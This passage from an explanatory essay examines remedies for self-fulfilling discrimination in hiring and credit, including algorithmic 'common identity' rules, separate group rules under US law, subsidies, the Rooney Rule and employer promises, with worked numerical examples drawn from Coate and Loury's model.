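Zhu proves that this rule forces employers to apply the same standard to both groups in Coate and Loury's model. Any equilibrium under the rule would also be an equilibrium without it, so the regulator can eventually lift it. But every equilibrium with equal treatment also survives under the rule, including the one with both groups at 26%. If the groups in the example are the same size, an employer hiring the unclear cases from both would gain 0.024 per applicant from the first group and lose 0.288 per applicant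 from the second. The employer would therefore set the cut-off above 64% and reject all the unclear cases. Common identity prevents the use of stand-ins for group membership, but it doesn't ensure that the groups reach the better equilibrium.

The proposal assumes that a regulator can inspect the model and its training data, and that the employer bases its decisions on the model. If a manager overrides the scores after an interview, the decision again depends on beliefs that nobody can check. Zhu's main result also assumes that the model's predictions are correct, though it still holds if the errors are small. It further assumes that training costs and the meaning of each characteristic are the same for both groups. Zhu reports that the rule still works to a significant extent when some of these assumptions fail, for example when the data are unrepresentative of one group.

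Selective labels are a particular problem because a firm that has never hired the second group's unclear cases can only guess how many of them are qualified. Zhu suggests giving less weight to predictions for a group with little data, which is a partial solution. The weight can even be zero, in which case the firm would score every applicant as if she belonged to the first group.

Three earlier empirical studies that Zhu discusses found that rules of this kind would raise acceptance rates for disadvantaged groups. The studies held the applicants fixed, so they show the immediate effect of such rules but not whether more people would train in response.

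### Separate rules and the law

A single rule can also cause harm. In the earlier example where groups A and B show their skills differently, the rule that suited A perfectly led 65% of A and 39% of B to train. If the firm used a separate rule for each group, 65% of each group would train. Liu and colleagues prove that separate rules never lower any group's qualification rate if a perfect rule exists for each group.

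When rules are imperfect, a group may have several equilibria of its own, and a separate rule for that group can keep it in a bad one. In the three-result example, a group that makes up 5% of applicants recovers to 52% if employers must use one standard for everyone, but stays at 26% if they can set its standard separately. In Liu and colleagues' simulation with credit scores and evenly spread costs, separate rules slightly raised the qualification rates of white and Asian borrowers and slightly lowered those of Black and Hispanic borrowers. A regulator would need to know how accurate the rules are within each group before deciding whether separate rules would help.

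*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) explains that US law generally forbids statistical discrimination even when it maximizes profit. The employer in the three-result example would therefore probably be breaking the law, and a firm that adopted separate rules to help a group would face similar objections. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 specifically bans different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Common identity avoids different cut-offs but needs group membership as an input, and a court might object to that even though the purpose is to apply the same standard to everyone.

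### Subsidies

Governments can pay employers to hire members of a group, pay the people who get the jobs, or pay towards the cost of training. Coate and Loury argue that payments to workers are usually safer than payments to employers, because they strengthen the incentive to train whatever standard employers set, while payments to employers work by getting them to lower that standard.

In the three-result example, an employer loses on average 0.95 times what a good hire earns the employer by hiring someone from the second group whose test result is unclear. A subsidy slightly above 0.95 per hire, in the same units, makes these hires profitable, 52% of the next cohort trains, and the subsidy can stop. But if the subsidy is above 3, employers profit from hiring even people who fail the test, and nobody trains. With continuous scores, no range is as clearly safe, because each increase in the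 subsidy lowers the hiring standard a little further, and a large subsidy can leave the group less qualified than it was at the start.

Bringing the second group to 50% under the strict rule would take a bonus of about 0.60 for each member who gets the job, on top of the reward of 0.65. A bonus of 0.50 would bring the group to 46%, and the improvement would disappear if the bonus ended. A grant of 0.24 towards training would also bring the group to 50%. It would cost the same as the 0.60 bonus, 0.12 per member of the group, because the bonus is larger but goes to fewer people. Coate and Loury don't consider grants in detail, because they assume that neither the government nor employers can observe who has trained. That assumption is reasonable for effort at school but less so for a recognized course.

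These amounts would have no effect in world B from the previous section, where people who don't train have costs above 0.52. A bonus is also useless if employers hire nobody from the group, since nobody can earn it. Coate and Loury think only a quota could make progress in that situation.

The calculations also assume that employers respond immediately when the qualification rate rises. Firms in Dianat and colleagues' laboratory experiment did not, so a real subsidy may have to last for several cohorts, even if one cohort would be enough in theory.

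Yang's experiment tested another way to share the cost. When underrated participants had to pay for the qualification only if they got the job, their investment rose by 24%. Qualified members of this group had a 70% chance of acceptance, so Coate and Loury's model would predict a 43% rise if costs were evenly spread. People may therefore respond less strongly than the model predicts.

The same arrangement should have a larger effect under the strict rule in the three-result example, where a trained person has only a 40% chance of getting the job. If she pays nothing when employers reject her, training is worthwhile at any cost up to the full reward of 0.65, so 65% of the group should choose to train. That would easily end the trap. But if the share who train rose by 24%, it would go only from 26% to 32%. Someone also has to pay for the training of people who don't get the job, as governments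 do when they write off student loans for graduates with low incomes.

Subsidies for one group can affect others when a firm uses one rule for everybody. In the version of the earlier example where training cost group A twice as much as group B, the firm always ended up with B's rule, and 19.5% of A trained. A subsidy that cut A's costs by a fifth would raise that to 24% under B's rule. It would also make an outcome with A's rule possible, but it wouldn't move the firm there. If something else led the firm to switch, the share who trained would rise to about 41% in A and fall from 65% to 39% in B. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, large subsidies for one group also lowered the qualification rates of others.

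### Trial hires and interviews

If employers underrate a group because they have too little data on it, a subsidy can encourage them to collect more. Komiyama and Noda propose such a subsidy for their model of firms that learn from each other's hires. For each candidate, the government calculates the highest skill still plausible given the data, and pays the firm the difference between that and the candidate's estimated skill.

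Suppose a minority candidate has an estimated skill of 60, but there is so little data that her true skill could be as high as 75. A majority candidate has an estimated skill of 70, which could be as high as 72. The subsidy for hiring each candidate is the gap between the two figures, 15 for the minority candidate and 2 for the majority candidate, so the firm hires the minority candidate. Her performance then makes the estimate for her group more precise, which reduces later subsidies. Over N hires, both the total loss from choosing the wrong candidates and the total cost of the subsidies grow roughly with the square root of N.

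The subsidy never quite reaches zero, so Komiyama and Noda also designed a version that stops once the uncertainty about a candidate falls below a set level. By then, firms keep learning without it, because applicants vary enough that some minority candidates will look better than all their rivals. The loss from wrong choices still grows with the square root of N, but the total subsidy hardly grows. In simulations of 1,000 hires, the temporary version cost much less than the permanent one and led to slightly better hiring. Ending the subsidy earlier saves money but increases the risk that firms continue to underrate the group.

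Komiyama and Noda studied a remedy that needs no public money, the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League introduced to make teams interview ethnic-minority candidates for head coach and other senior jobs. In their model, a firm interviews two finalists and learns more about each. Without the rule, both finalists usually come from the majority, so the underrated group rarely gets a chance. With the rule, a minority finalist sometimes does well enough in the interview to get the job, and the firm learns from hiring her. The rule works well only if firms learn a lot from interviews that they couldn't learn from the CV. Otherwise, the finalist who looked weaker beforehand will nearly always lose.

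A permanent interview rule makes hiring worse even when firms judge everyone accurately. If there are many majority candidates and one minority candidate, the second-best majority candidate will often be stronger than the minority candidate but won't get an interview. The resulting loss grows in proportion to the number of hires. In the simulations, a rule that ended after the first 100 of 1,000 hires made hiring both fairer and better than it was with no rule. Komiyama and Noda conclude that both remedies should be temporary.

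Research on real hiring provides some evidence for the same principle of favouring uncertain candidates. Komiyama and Noda report that Bergman, Li and Raymond applied it when choosing whom to interview, and that it improved the quality and diversity of interviewees.

The workers in Komiyama and Noda's model have fixed skills. If members of a group have instead stopped training because they expect rejection, more data alone won't help the group.

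### Promises to applicants

A trial can end self-fulfilling discrimination if people know about it before they decide whether to train. Suppose all employers in the three-result example promise to hire the second group's unclear cases from the next cohort. If everyone believes the promise, 52% of that cohort trains, and employers have no reason to go back to rejecting unclear cases. If nobody believes it, only 26% trains, and employers lose money and start rejecting them again.

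The promise works only if about 92% or more of the group believes it. Believers train if their costs are below 0.52, while everyone else trains only if their costs are below 0.26. If 90% believe the promise, 49.4% of the group trains, which is just too few. The required share of believers would be lower if the better equilibrium were further above the tipping point.

A promise that covers several cohorts is safer, because later applicants can see whether employers kept it with earlier ones. Suppose nobody in the first cohort believes the promise and everybody in later cohorts does. Compared with the strict rule, employers earn 0.288 less per applicant from the first cohort and 0.128 more per applicant from each later one, so they make up the loss within three more cohorts. Unless one employer dominates the market, employers would have to make the promise together.

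Software could make the promise easier to believe. Employers could publish the rule before people decide whether to train, and an independent auditor could check that the program follows it. People who have been treated unfairly for years may still doubt the promise, as in Craig and Fryer's thought experiment about the Civil Rights Act.

The promise would fail in world B even if everyone believed it, so the training-grant experiment from the previous section would be worth running first.
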